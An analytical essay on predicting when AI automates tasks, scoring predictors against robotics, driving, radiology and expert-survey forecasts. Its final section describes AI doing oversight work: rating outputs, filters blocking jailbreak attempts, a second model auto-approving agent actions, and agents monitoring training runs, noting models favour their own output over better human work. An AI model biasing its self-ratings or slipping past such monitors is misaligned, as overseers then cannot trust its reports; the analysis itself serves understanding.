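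Classifying photographs is a poor fit for Moravec's paradox. Vision is one of the oldest skills on Moravec's list, but AI matched people at classifying photographs in 2015, years before it could draft a business letter. AI as Normal Technology notes that researchers used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox and stopped after the breakthrough of 2012 and 2013. The main ideas behind that breakthrough date from the 1980s, but researchers hadn't yet tried them on fast graphics chips. In 2010, nobody could have predicted the breakthrough from an evolutionary argument.

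AI as Normal Technology also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill that is easy for computers. The reasoning programs Moravec admired worked only on narrow problems with fixed rules, such as stacking blocks. Reasoning about law or medicine draws on common sense, which is supposed to be one of the ancient skills that are hard for computers. Recent AI proofs of open mathematical problems don't refute this objection, because mathematics also has exact rules.

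### Robots in other people's homes

The best recent test of household robots comes from Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots. In September 2026 it published results from 30 homes that were new to its robots, where they tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds after practising these chores elsewhere. The robots completed 56% of the trials (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*), or 237 out of 420 (爱范儿, 2026, *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家*).

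Figure's scoring was strict. A robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying test, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. But the robots were slow, taking more than five minutes to fold four towels in one video described in 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). Figure cautions that it hasn't solved general humanoid robotics, so the capability date for handling household objects is still "not yet".

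When Figure trained the same system on the same chores without its recordings of human behaviour, the success rate was only 9%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from a shortage of data, which a company can reduce. Figure says it now gathers 35 minutes of new recordings every second, or nearly six years' worth a day. The availability of data is a better guide to how soon robots will learn these chores than evolution, which may explain why people need so little practice at them.

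Physical work isn't always automated late, either. Salvador reports that factories had five million industrial robots in 2025. At a BMW plant, an earlier Figure robot loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, roughly one every 50 seconds. In Beijing this year, a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record, according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). Predictable surroundings seem to matter more than the age of the skill. Running is ancient, but a track is flat and doesn't change. A shirt changes shape whenever someone picks it up, and no robot can yet reliably do the laundry from start to finish.

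Moravec's paradox is about when AI becomes able to do a task. It affects when firms use AI for that task only because they can't use a robot that doesn't work. They can, however, sell robots that people control remotely, which moves the work elsewhere without automating it. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reports that Tau Robotics began offering humanoid cleaners in San Francisco in July for $30 an hour. Its chief executive says that AI can't yet fully control a humanoid, so a person operates each robot from a central location.

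### When a mistake costs too much

A firm choosing between a person and an AI has to count the cost of mistakes as well as the cost of the work. If the person charges $w$ per task, the AI costs $c$, their error rates are $e_P$ and $e_{AI}$, and each mistake costs $L$, the AI is cheaper when:

$$(e_{AI} - e_P) \times L < w - c$$

Suppose a person charges $10 per task and makes one mistake in 100 tasks, while an AI costs $1 per task and makes two. The AI is then cheaper overall as long as a mistake costs less than $900. A wrong word on a menu costs much less than that, and a missed cancer costs far more.

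If the AI makes fewer mistakes than the person, the left side is negative, and expensive mistakes become a reason to automate sooner. The cost of errors should delay automation only while AI is less reliable than people, or while nobody can show that it is more reliable. Showing that it is more reliable can take years when mistakes are rare.

American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, because a fleet with the same rate as human drivers would have a 5% chance of getting that far without one. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance. Injury crashes are much more common, so a fleet can gather evidence about them sooner.

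### Driving in cities and on freeways

Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. In the company's own analysis, they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That is close to the 85% in the 2023 study, over 38 times the distance, which supports 2023 as the capability date for city driving.

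Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, which is large for a taxi company but a tiny share of all driving. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and Waymo's driverless miles to date equal less than an hour of that traffic.

Waymo has done less well on freeways. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from them, calling its driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. One had also tried to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, for the second time in 2026. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all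 US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no car crashed in these incidents, but the regulator still acted. A good average safety record doesn't resolve its concern, because Waymo's cars share their software. A fault in one car may recur in hundreds of others at similar construction sites until engineers fix it, whereas one person driving into a closed lane is little evidence that others will. An error rate measured on ordinary days can also miss a rare situation in which the whole fleet would fail together.

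The cost of errors thus affects both dates for driving. People crash so rarely that a system must be extremely reliable to match them, which delayed the capability date until 2023. The need to prove that reliability in each new city and on each new type of road is delaying the use date further.

### What radiologists still do

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. He was about right on mammograms, which have a capability date of 2020, but wrong about the demand for radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American radiology programmes had offered a record 1,208 training positions that year, 4% more than in 2024. Average pay had risen to $520,000, and vacancies were at a record high.

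One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent about a third of their time on it, and much of the rest talking with patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. A program that finds breast cancer on mammograms can't find a broken wrist or a blood clot, so replacing a radiologist would take many programs, each with its own evidence that it works. If AI makes reading faster, hospitals may also order more scans.

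Because a missed cancer can do serious harm, the large Swedish trial of AI in mammography kept a person looking at every image. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the trial, the AI scored each woman's risk, and most mammograms with low scores went to one radiologist instead of two, which reduced the reading workload.

AI can work alone where a mistake is easier to correct. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a system that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the result. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit to an eye specialist. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually develops slowly and patients have regular checks. Reading mammograms and reading retinal photographs require similar skills from AI, and their capability dates are only four years apart. The two tasks differ more in how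 AI is used, which seems to depend more on the consequences of errors than on the difficulty of the task.

### When the person is cheaper

An AI that can do a task safely may still cost more than the worker. In a 2024 paper on computer vision, Svanberg, Thompson and colleagues give the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. The bakers spend about 6% of their time checking whether ingredients have gone off, so a camera system that did this perfectly would save about $14,400 a year, but building and maintaining it would cost far more. The researchers estimated that, of the wages US employers pay for visual tasks that AI could do, only 23% go to tasks that would be cheaper to automate.

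That study treated each task as either automated or not. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that choose how accurate an AI to buy and leave the remaining work to people. It applies the model to 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, using a survey of 3,778 workers and experts to establish how accurate each task's results must be.

Each further improvement in accuracy costs more because it needs much more data and computing than the last. Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to work out how much labour a given accuracy saves. For a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely, an AI that is right 90% of the time removes about 53% of the uncertainty, and a person has to resolve the rest.

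This can make partial automation the cheapest choice. Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a year for such decisions, labour falls in proportion to uncertainty, and halving the AI's error rate quadruples its cost.

| AI accuracy | Cost of the AI | Labour saved | Net saving for one firm | Net saving per firm if 20 firms share the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $10,000 | $53,000 | $43,000 | $53,000 |
| 95% | $40,000 | $71,000 | $31,000 | $69,000 |
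| 97.5% | $160,000 | $83,000 | −$77,000 | $75,000 |

A firm on its own should buy the 90% system and keep people for almost half the work, even though a better system exists. If 20 similar firms share the cost, the 97.5% system becomes the best choice of the three, and the firms keep people for only about a sixth of the work.

In the full model, when each firm builds its own system, automation saves money on visual tasks that account for about 11% of the wages paid for such tasks. Most of that comes from partial automation. The share rises sharply when one system serves the whole economy. The 11% and the earlier 23% come from different cost models, so the lower figure doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often cheapest in the long run. If they are right, people will still do part of some tasks long after AI becomes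 able to do them.

Robots have a similar problem because each one costs money to build. Tau's humanoids cost $50,000 each to make, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. At $30 an hour, a robot must work nearly 1,700 hours to earn back that amount, before Tau pays for operators or repairs. Software costs almost nothing to copy, which helps explain why AI translation spread so much faster than driverless taxis.

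Price mainly changes the use date, which it can delay or, as with free AI translation, bring forward. It can also delay the capability date when a task is worth so little that nobody pays to build a system for it. Current AI may easily be good enough for a camera that spots stale flour as well as a baker does, but nobody can test this fairly until someone builds one.

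## The predictors compared on the same record

AI researchers have published several large sets of forecasts in advance. These forecasts are the best place to begin because hindsight couldn't have influenced them.

### What AI researchers expected

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers from May and June 2016, a few months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The survey asked when each of 32 tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could build a system for it within a year if it chose to. Each researcher considered four of the tasks. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* later compared the answers with what had happened by 2023 and with the answers to a 2022 repeat of the survey.

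The table shows eight of the tasks. The last column uses Alexander's dates for the games, speech, Python and essays. The two mathematics rows use the 2025 olympiad results and the 2026 proofs of open problems as rough stand-ins.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | When AI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | 2024 | not by 2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2027 | 2019 |
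| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | 2027 | not yet |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2024 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best students at the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2027 | about 2025 |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2037 | about 2026 |

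The 2016 researchers did well on average. By Alexander's count, they put six tasks too early and six too late, and only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range. Alexander was especially impressed by their date for the history essay, 2023, but its apparent accuracy depended on how the survey asked the question. The version he used went to only half the researchers. The rest were asked for the chance that AI could write the essay within ten years, and their median answer was 25%, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

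Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, tested whether the 2016 forecasts got the order of tasks right, and not just the average date, by shuffling the forecasts among the tasks. Levermore compared the real and shuffled forecasts using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast probability and what happened. A score of 0 is perfect, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The real forecasts scored 0.21 and the shuffled ones 0.31, so the forecasters had some idea which tasks would come first. But Levermore shuffled only once, and a different shuffle would have given a different score.

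The concordance of the 2016 medians with Alexander's dates is 0.63, if every task that AI hadn't done by 2023 counts as later than those it had. This figure is this reference's own calculation, based on 268 pairs, with half a point for each tie in the forecasts. One reason it isn't higher is that the researchers gave 15 of the 32 tasks a median of exactly ten years, so their forecasts don't rank those tasks against each other.

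The researchers did worse in 2022. All nine tasks that arrived did so before their median predicted dates. The researchers expected AI to win at top-level poker in 2027, although it had done so in 2019. Alexander puts the correlation between their predicted order and the actual one at 0.1 to 0.2, which would be a concordance of 0.55 to 0.60 if it is a rank correlation like τ. He suspects that people usually say a medium-hard task is five to ten years away, regardless of when they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the predicted wait for the median task fell by only three years. If he is right, some of the accuracy in 2016 was luck.

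Several near-term dates had already moved earlier in a late 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest repeat, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 and covered 39 tasks. Dates for the 32 older tasks moved one year earlier on average. Since a year had also passed, the expected wait had shrunk by about two years.

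The researchers surveyed in 2023 still expected mathematics to come last. They estimated that AI would need 17 years to install the wiring in a new house, 22 years to prove publishable theorems routinely and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem. AI solved such problems within three years, while robots still can't reliably fold towels in an unfamiliar home. When the survey asked which occupation would be among the last that machines could fully take over, the most common type of answer was computer and mathematical work, with 91 mentions.

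The researchers seem to have based their forecasts on how hard the work is for people. They expected AI to master laundry and simple games early, and best-selling novels and mathematical research late. Their forecasts were furthest off on laundry and mathematics, where human effort is also a poor predictor. Levermore judged in 2023 that AI had progressed faster than they expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

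### The 2017 criteria

In *What can machine learning do?*, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) listed eight criteria for identifying tasks suited to machine learning, but gave no dates. The table paraphrases the criteria.

| A suitable task | How the criterion has fared |
|---|---|
| 1. turns well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs | Failed as a limit: AI drafts business texts from loose requests |
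| 2. has large digital collections of inputs with outputs, or makes them possible | Mostly held, though language models also learn from plain text |
| 3. gives clear feedback on measurable goals | Held, and mattered more after 2024 |
| 4. needs no long chains of reasoning that rely on background knowledge | Failed |
| 5. needs no detailed explanation of the decision | Partly failed: models explain themselves fluently, though the explanation may not match how they reached the answer |
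| 6. tolerates errors | Held for use dates |
| 7. doesn't change quickly | Partly held: a prompt can supply new facts, but construction zones still caught out Waymo's cars |
| 8. needs no dexterity or mobility | Held in homes, but not on production lines |

The fourth criterion is based on Ng's one-second rule. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell expected machine learning to do well on video games that reward quick reactions, and less well on games where the right move depends on distant events and general knowledge. They exempted chess and Go because a program can simulate them perfectly and produce millions of labelled examples. They thought most real work could not be simulated this way.

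That was a fair description of AI in 2017. Language models later acquired the background knowledge from text and produced the long chains by writing them out. Planned Obsolescence reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's Fable had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours of play. The game requires players to remember where things are and what happened hours ago.

Brynjolfsson and Mitchell limited their criteria to the "currently dominant" method, which was learning from labelled examples. One criterion failed when the method changed, but their third still held. Based on the third, they expected machines to take over even creative tasks where people can state the goal precisely and a program can judge the solutions. That conclusion looks even better now, and Wei's law made much the same claim eight years later.

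### Rules for scoring the fourteen tasks

Neither the surveys nor the 2017 criteria compare the four predictors directly. A direct comparison requires scoring each of the fourteen tasks on every predictor, with 1 for the tasks that AI should automate first according to that predictor. The scoring rules below do not use the dates.

| Score | Thinking time | Task length | Verifiability | Data availability |
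|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about a second | up to 5 minutes | a program scores an attempt in seconds, from a stored answer if necessary | over a million examples |
| 2 | up to 5 minutes | up to an hour | a competent person can judge in minutes | 10,000 to a million |
| 3 | up to an hour | up to a working week | an expert needs up to a day | under 10,000 |
| 4 | longer | longer | a verdict takes longer, or experts often disagree | not used |

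Thinking time means the longest pause a person normally needs before any one decision. Each example in the data is one recorded decision or one finished piece of work. The scores for verifiability and data describe the situation at the end of 2015, so they exclude data that companies later collected to solve the problem. The bands for the amount of data are wide because the estimates are rough.

The next table gives the scores, with the tasks in order of capability date.

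| Task | Thinking time | Task length | Verifiability | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying a photograph | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choosing a Go move | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transcribing speech | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Translating a document | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Reading a mammogram | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Determining a protein's structure | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Writing a short program | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Driving in city traffic | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
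| Drafting a short business text | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Solving a competition mathematics problem | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Making a day-long software change | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Proving an open mathematical problem | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Handling household objects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Designing a useful AI evaluation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Driving gets a 4 for verifiability because crashes are so rare that judging safety takes millions of miles of driving. Reading mammograms and predicting protein structures each get a 1 because old scans come with the patient's later diagnosis and the protein archive holds measured structures, so a program can check an answer immediately.

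### Concordance on both sets of dates

Fourteen tasks form 91 pairs. Pairs with the same date are excluded, as are pairs where AI has automated neither task. This leaves 86 pairs for capability dates and 66 for use dates. A predictor gets one point for each pair it puts in the right order and half a point for each pair where it gives both tasks the same score.

| Predictor | Capability dates | Use dates |
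|---|---|---|
| Thinking time | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Task length | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Verifiability | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Data availability | 0.72 | 0.74 |

The scores and the calculation are original to this reference. Fourteen tasks are too few to separate predictors with similar scores. A predictor unrelated to the dates would score between 0.40 and 0.60 about two-thirds of the time. All four predictors score above 0.60, but the gap between the best and the worst is about as large as chance could produce.

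Task length does a little worse with the exact times from the table of dates than with the bands, scoring 0.66 on capability dates and 0.60 on use dates. The bands help because they treat a 25-minute letter and a 40-minute transcription as equally long.

### Scores that change the ranking

Verifiability leads on capability dates only because tasks were scored as checkable when stored answers exist. A program can mark a reading of an old mammogram, but for a new patient nobody may know for years whether the reading was right. Checking an answer for a new protein takes laboratory work. If those two tasks are scored 4 instead of 1, verifiability falls to 0.70, behind data availability and just behind task length. If photographs and transcripts are also scored 2, because a person has to check each new one, it falls to 0.65 and comes last.

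On use dates, verifiability still scores 0.76 under the same stricter rule, slightly above data availability. This makes sense because a company training a model can use old cases with known answers, but a customer has only the new result and needs some way to judge it. Those known answers are also data, so part of verifiability's success in the first table is equally due to data availability.

Data availability can also take first place. Public records of software changes mostly show the finished code, not the day's work that led to it. If a stricter count rates the software task 2 instead of 1 for that reason, data availability rises to 0.77. Car companies kept most of their driving data to themselves in 2015, and if driving also becomes a 2, data availability reaches 0.80 and leads.

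Dropping household objects and protein structures, with every score unchanged, raises the concordance of task length to 0.86, ahead of verifiability at 0.83, thinking time at 0.76 and data availability at 0.69. So human effort predicts the order of the remaining tasks quite well. Someone who expected AI to automate short tasks first would have been roughly right about most office work but badly wrong about the two dropped tasks, one of which is quick but needs hands, while the other is slow but had fifty years of measurements behind it. But a forecaster in 2015 had no reason to drop those two tasks, and leaving out the failures would improve any predictor.

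### Pairs that differ in one respect

Comparisons between well-matched tasks might break the tie. Six pairs in the score table differ on one predictor only:

| Pair | What differs | Capability dates |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, Go move | thinking time | 2015, 2016 |
| Transcription, short program | thinking time | 2016, 2022 |
| Photograph, transcription | task length | 2015, 2016 |
| Transcription, city driving | verifiability | 2016, 2023 |
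| Go move, mammogram | data availability | 2016, 2020 |
| Open mathematical problem, AI evaluation | data availability | 2026, not yet |

In all six pairs, the predictor that differed between the two tasks correctly indicated which one AI learned first. This suggests that each predictor carries some information of its own, but six pairs with tasks in common are too few to rank the predictors. The pairs are also only loosely matched; for example, driving differs from transcription in physical danger as well as verifiability.

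Translation and business writing have the same score on all four predictors, yet their capability dates are five years apart. A likely reason is that systems in 2018 needed examples that paired an input with its output. Published translations pair each sentence with its source, while a letter in an archive rarely comes with the request that prompted it. Neither the count of examples nor anything else in the table measures whether the data comes in such pairs.

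Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 include a better-matched pair of tasks. In January she gave AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and the same chance of organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Either task might take a capable person a few hours. In July several AI systems got perfect scores at the olympiad. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence, Cotra had found no clear case of an AI organising such a party, though she thought a system might manage it with enough setup and spending. AI was still far from organising a wedding, to which she had given a 20% chance.

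Human effort gives little reason to expect this gap. Verifiability gives more, because examiners can mark a proof in an afternoon, while a party planner may not discover a mistake until the day of the party. Planning a party also depends on other people answering messages. Cotra notes that she chose her test tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which made them easier for AI. More ordinary tasks might therefore have lagged further.

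Comparisons from outside the list give a rough estimate of how many years of delay each property adds. Going from a one-hour software task to an eight-hour one takes three doublings of the time horizon, or 11 months at the recent doubling time of 3.6 months and 21 months at the older one of seven months. Greenblatt estimates that the horizon is 40 to 60 times as long on easily checked software as on ordinary company work. That gap is between five and six doublings, or about one and a half to three and a half years. In translation, languages with little training data lag those with plenty by more than two years.

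On these figures, a large difference in verifiability or data delays automation somewhat more than an eightfold difference in length does. But a large enough difference in length can outweigh either. An hour-long task and a three-month one are about nine doublings apart, while an eightfold difference is three. Which predictor is best therefore depends on how far apart the tasks are on each.

### Three periods of training

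If the best predictor depends on how companies train AI, it should have changed as they moved from labelled examples to records and then to practice. The next table, which uses capability dates, tests this by assigning each pair to the period in which AI learned the earlier of the two tasks.

| Period | Pairs | Thinking time | Task length | Verifiability | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 45 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
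| 2020–2023 | 33 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 2024–2026 | 8 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The predictors can't be told apart in the first period. Tasks involving photographs, Go, speech and translation were quick, well recorded and fairly easy to check, so all four predictors implied that they would be automated early. Anyone generalising from those early successes could have chosen any of the four with equal confidence.

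In the later rows, verifiability seems to become the best predictor. The training methods suggest that data availability should have been the best predictor in the middle period, when language models learned from records. But companies had plenty of business letters and driving data long before 2023, so the amount of data can't explain why AI automated letter writing and driving so late. The tasks involving mammograms, proteins and short programs came earlier, and all of them had stored answers or tests.

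Verifiability scored no better than chance after 2024, though it should have been the best predictor in that period, when models learned by practising on problems that a program could check. However, that row has only eight pairs, and six of them involve household objects or AI evaluations, the two tasks AI still can't do. Data availability does well because both tasks have little data.

Verifiability scores poorly partly because the rule rates open problems, which are slow to check, while models practise on problems with known answers. If mathematics and software are instead given a 1 based on their practice problems, verifiability's score for the period rises to 0.88. That may be the right way to apply Wei's law, which is about training, but it is a change made after seeing the results. It also helps a forecaster only if people can say in advance which practice problems will build the skill.

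Thinking time and task length both become steadily worse predictors, and thinking time declines more, from 0.78 to 0.59 to 0.31. The last figure is based on almost no data, but the decline is consistent with the history of written reasoning.

### Adding the predictors together

Since each predictor misses different tasks, a combination should do better than any one of them. The simplest combination is to add the scores for task length, verifiability and data availability, and expect AI to automate the tasks with the lowest totals first. This gives a concordance of 0.84 on both capability dates and use dates. Adding thinking time leaves the concordance on capability dates unchanged and slightly lowers it on use dates, so thinking time contributes nothing once task length is in the sum.

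A task's worst score may alone determine when it is automated. This rule reaches only 0.78 on capability dates. It puts protein structures among the last tasks because the laboratory work takes so long. When the scores are summed, good data and stored answers make up for that length. Strength in one respect therefore seems able to compensate for weakness in another.

The sum still places handling household objects before making day-long software changes. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's eighth criterion would have prevented this mistake. Putting tasks that need dexterity in changing surroundings last raises concordance on capability dates to 0.90. The criterion dates from 2017, so it wasn't invented afterwards to explain the error, but handling household objects is the only task on the list that tests it.

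In words, the combined rule would be:

1. Put work that needs skilled hands in unpredictable places late.
2. Among the rest, expect AI to learn first the tasks with many usable examples and a cheap, reliable check, including checks on similar practice problems.
3. Where those are about equal, expect shorter tasks first, and measure the longest part that nobody can usefully divide.
4. To predict use, move a task later if mistakes are expensive and nobody can yet show that AI makes fewer of them, or if the system costs more than the worker. Move it earlier if users can judge each result themselves.

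The main argument against such a rule is that it has too many parts for the evidence. With four predictors, several ways to combine them and only fourteen tasks, someone was likely to find a formula that scores above 0.80. Equal weights reduce this risk a little because they aren't tuned to the dates. A single predictor is also easier to prove wrong, because defenders of a four-step rule can blame a wrong prediction on whichever step suits them.

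Researchers who study employment already use combined scores. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) splits the tasks in O*NET into 99,157 smaller pieces, so that preparing a tax return includes gathering documents, computing income and authorising the submission. Three language models rated how much time AI could save on each piece, whether AI could finish it without a person, and whether people keep an advantage because of physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement. Each occupation's score combines all three ratings.

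Dominski and colleagues repeated the ratings for four stages of AI, from before chatbots to the agents of 2026. Occupations whose scores rose most also tended to have the highest rates of AI use in a survey of workers. This comparison gives better evidence about use than fourteen tasks can, and splitting the tasks avoids treating a whole tax return as a single task. But the models made the ratings in 2026, with information about how the earlier stages had turned out, and they rated what AI could already do. Nobody has yet shown that a score of this kind predicts the next stage.

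The two tasks AI still can't do are handling household objects and designing useful evaluations. Without the step about skilled hands, the combined rule predicts that AI will do the first well before the second (the totals are 6 and 11). With that step, the order reverses. Which task AI does first will be a small test of whether dexterity deserves its own rule or was hard mostly because data was scarce. Companies such as Figure are now spending heavily to end that shortage.

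## Which oversight tasks AI already does

Oversight includes designing a useful evaluation, one of the two tasks on the list that AI still can't do, and the much quicker job of approving or rejecting what an AI agent proposes to do. The table divides oversight into nine tasks and shows how long each takes a competent person and who mostly does it in late 2026. Most of these time figures are rough estimates. The last column is partly inference from what AI companies have disclosed, because they rarely publish what share of their checks a machine does.

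| Oversight task | Human time | Who mostly does it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating a model's output | one to ten minutes | AI, with people for samples and specialist subjects |
| Screening a conversation for misuse | about a minute | AI, with people for some flagged cases |
| Approving an agent's action | a few seconds | software for routine actions, people for risky ones |
| Watching a training run | minutes per check, for weeks | AI agents, with people on call |
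| Reviewing a code change | about an hour | AI and people together |
| Auditing a model's behaviour | days to weeks | AI runs many of the tests, people plan and interpret them |
| Designing a useful evaluation | weeks to months | people |
| Judging a research claim | hours to weeks | people, with AI help |
| Deciding whether to release or pause | hours, after weeks of gathering evidence | people |

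### Rating outputs and screening conversations

Training a model to give better answers takes a huge number of ratings. At first, people supplied them by reading two answers and choosing the better one. In December 2022, Anthropic described a way to give part of this work to AI. The model writes two answers, an AI chooses the one that better follows a short list of written principles, and these choices guide the training. Anthropic used AI to rate harmlessness but still had people rate helpfulness.

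In 2023, Google researchers compared training on AI ratings with training on human ratings for summarising text. Human judges preferred a model trained on AI ratings to the same model without such training 71% of the time, and one trained on human ratings 73% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant. People still have to write the principles that guide the AI's ratings and compare some of those ratings with their own.

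Companies now also use AI ratings to measure their own progress. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, under a person's supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. This is a reason for caution, because Epoch AI found in November that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

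Screening for misuse involves too many conversations for people to read them all. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day. At a minute each, reading them would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour days. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and an AI filter flags 95% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest, it flags about 11,000 a day. Reviewing those at five minutes each would take about 114 people, though more than nine in ten of the flagged conversations would be harmless.

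Real filters can be about this accurate. In early 2025 Anthropic tested AI filters on 10,000 artificial attempts to get dangerous information from a model. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. The test measured blocking, not decisions about whether to ban a customer or call the police, which are slower and have more at stake.

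### Approving what an agent does

A person can approve one command in seconds, but agents now issue too many for a person to approve each one. The Rundown AI reports that in October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and that more than two-thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. At that average running time, a researcher would spend 7.6 hours a day approving actions if each agent took one action a minute and each approval took ten seconds.

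Companies let software approve most of an AI agent's actions. The simplest method is a fixed list of permitted commands. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, also has a mode in which a second model decides which actions can go ahead without the user's approval.

People still approve the actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The engineer made one decision instead of dozens. But that decision takes more than a few seconds if the engineer wants to understand the repair, so the average human approval probably takes longer as the number of approvals falls.

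### OpenAI's study of its own agents

The best evidence on watching training runs comes from OpenAI's November 18 study of how often coding agents finish its researchers' tasks without help.

OpenAI had explained in September how it makes such estimates. An AI agent classifies each task as a success or a failure, and OpenAI sorts the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It leaves out tasks whose result is uncertain. This probably overstates how often the agents succeed. OpenAI can tell whether a repaired program runs, but a misleading analysis may never have a clear outcome, in which case it isn't counted as a failure.

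| Estimated human time | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Longer tasks were harder in both March and October, but length mattered less in October. Doubling a task's length halved the odds of success in March and cut them by about 37% in October. In the units of METR's time horizons, this means the slope fell from about 0.7 per doubling to less than 0.5.

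The type of work mattered much more than task length. The odds of success were about 11 times as high for monitoring training runs (79% success) as for writing the code that serves models to users (25%). At the rate measured in October, a task would have to be about 40 times as long to lower the odds that much. Differences in length between the two kinds of task may explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain most of it, because few assignments at OpenAI can be 40 times as long as others in the same study.

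A score of 79% is good but not high enough to be safe for oversight, because it combines two kinds of error with very different consequences. A false alarm wastes a researcher's time, while a missed fault may waste weeks of computing or let a dangerous behaviour develop. A company could reasonably let agents do the routine monitoring and still want a person to read their reports.

#### Researchers choose what to delegate

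OpenAI's caveat that the mix of tasks changed is serious, because researchers who learn what to delegate could raise the success rate even if the agents didn't improve. Suppose agents finish 60% of clearly described tasks and 10% of vague ones in both months. If the share of clearly described tasks rises from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, as it did in the study.

That is an extreme case, and the bias could also go the other way. In September OpenAI reported that its researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on. If the tasks within each time band got harder, the figures understate how much the agents improved.

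The agents also depend on human help, which the headline figures exclude. Over the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Faisal reports that, by the investor Ramez Naam's calculations, agents reach 80% success only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam also answers the objection that some assignments were impossible and would therefore make the agents look worse than they are.

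OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents, though the choice was hypothetical.

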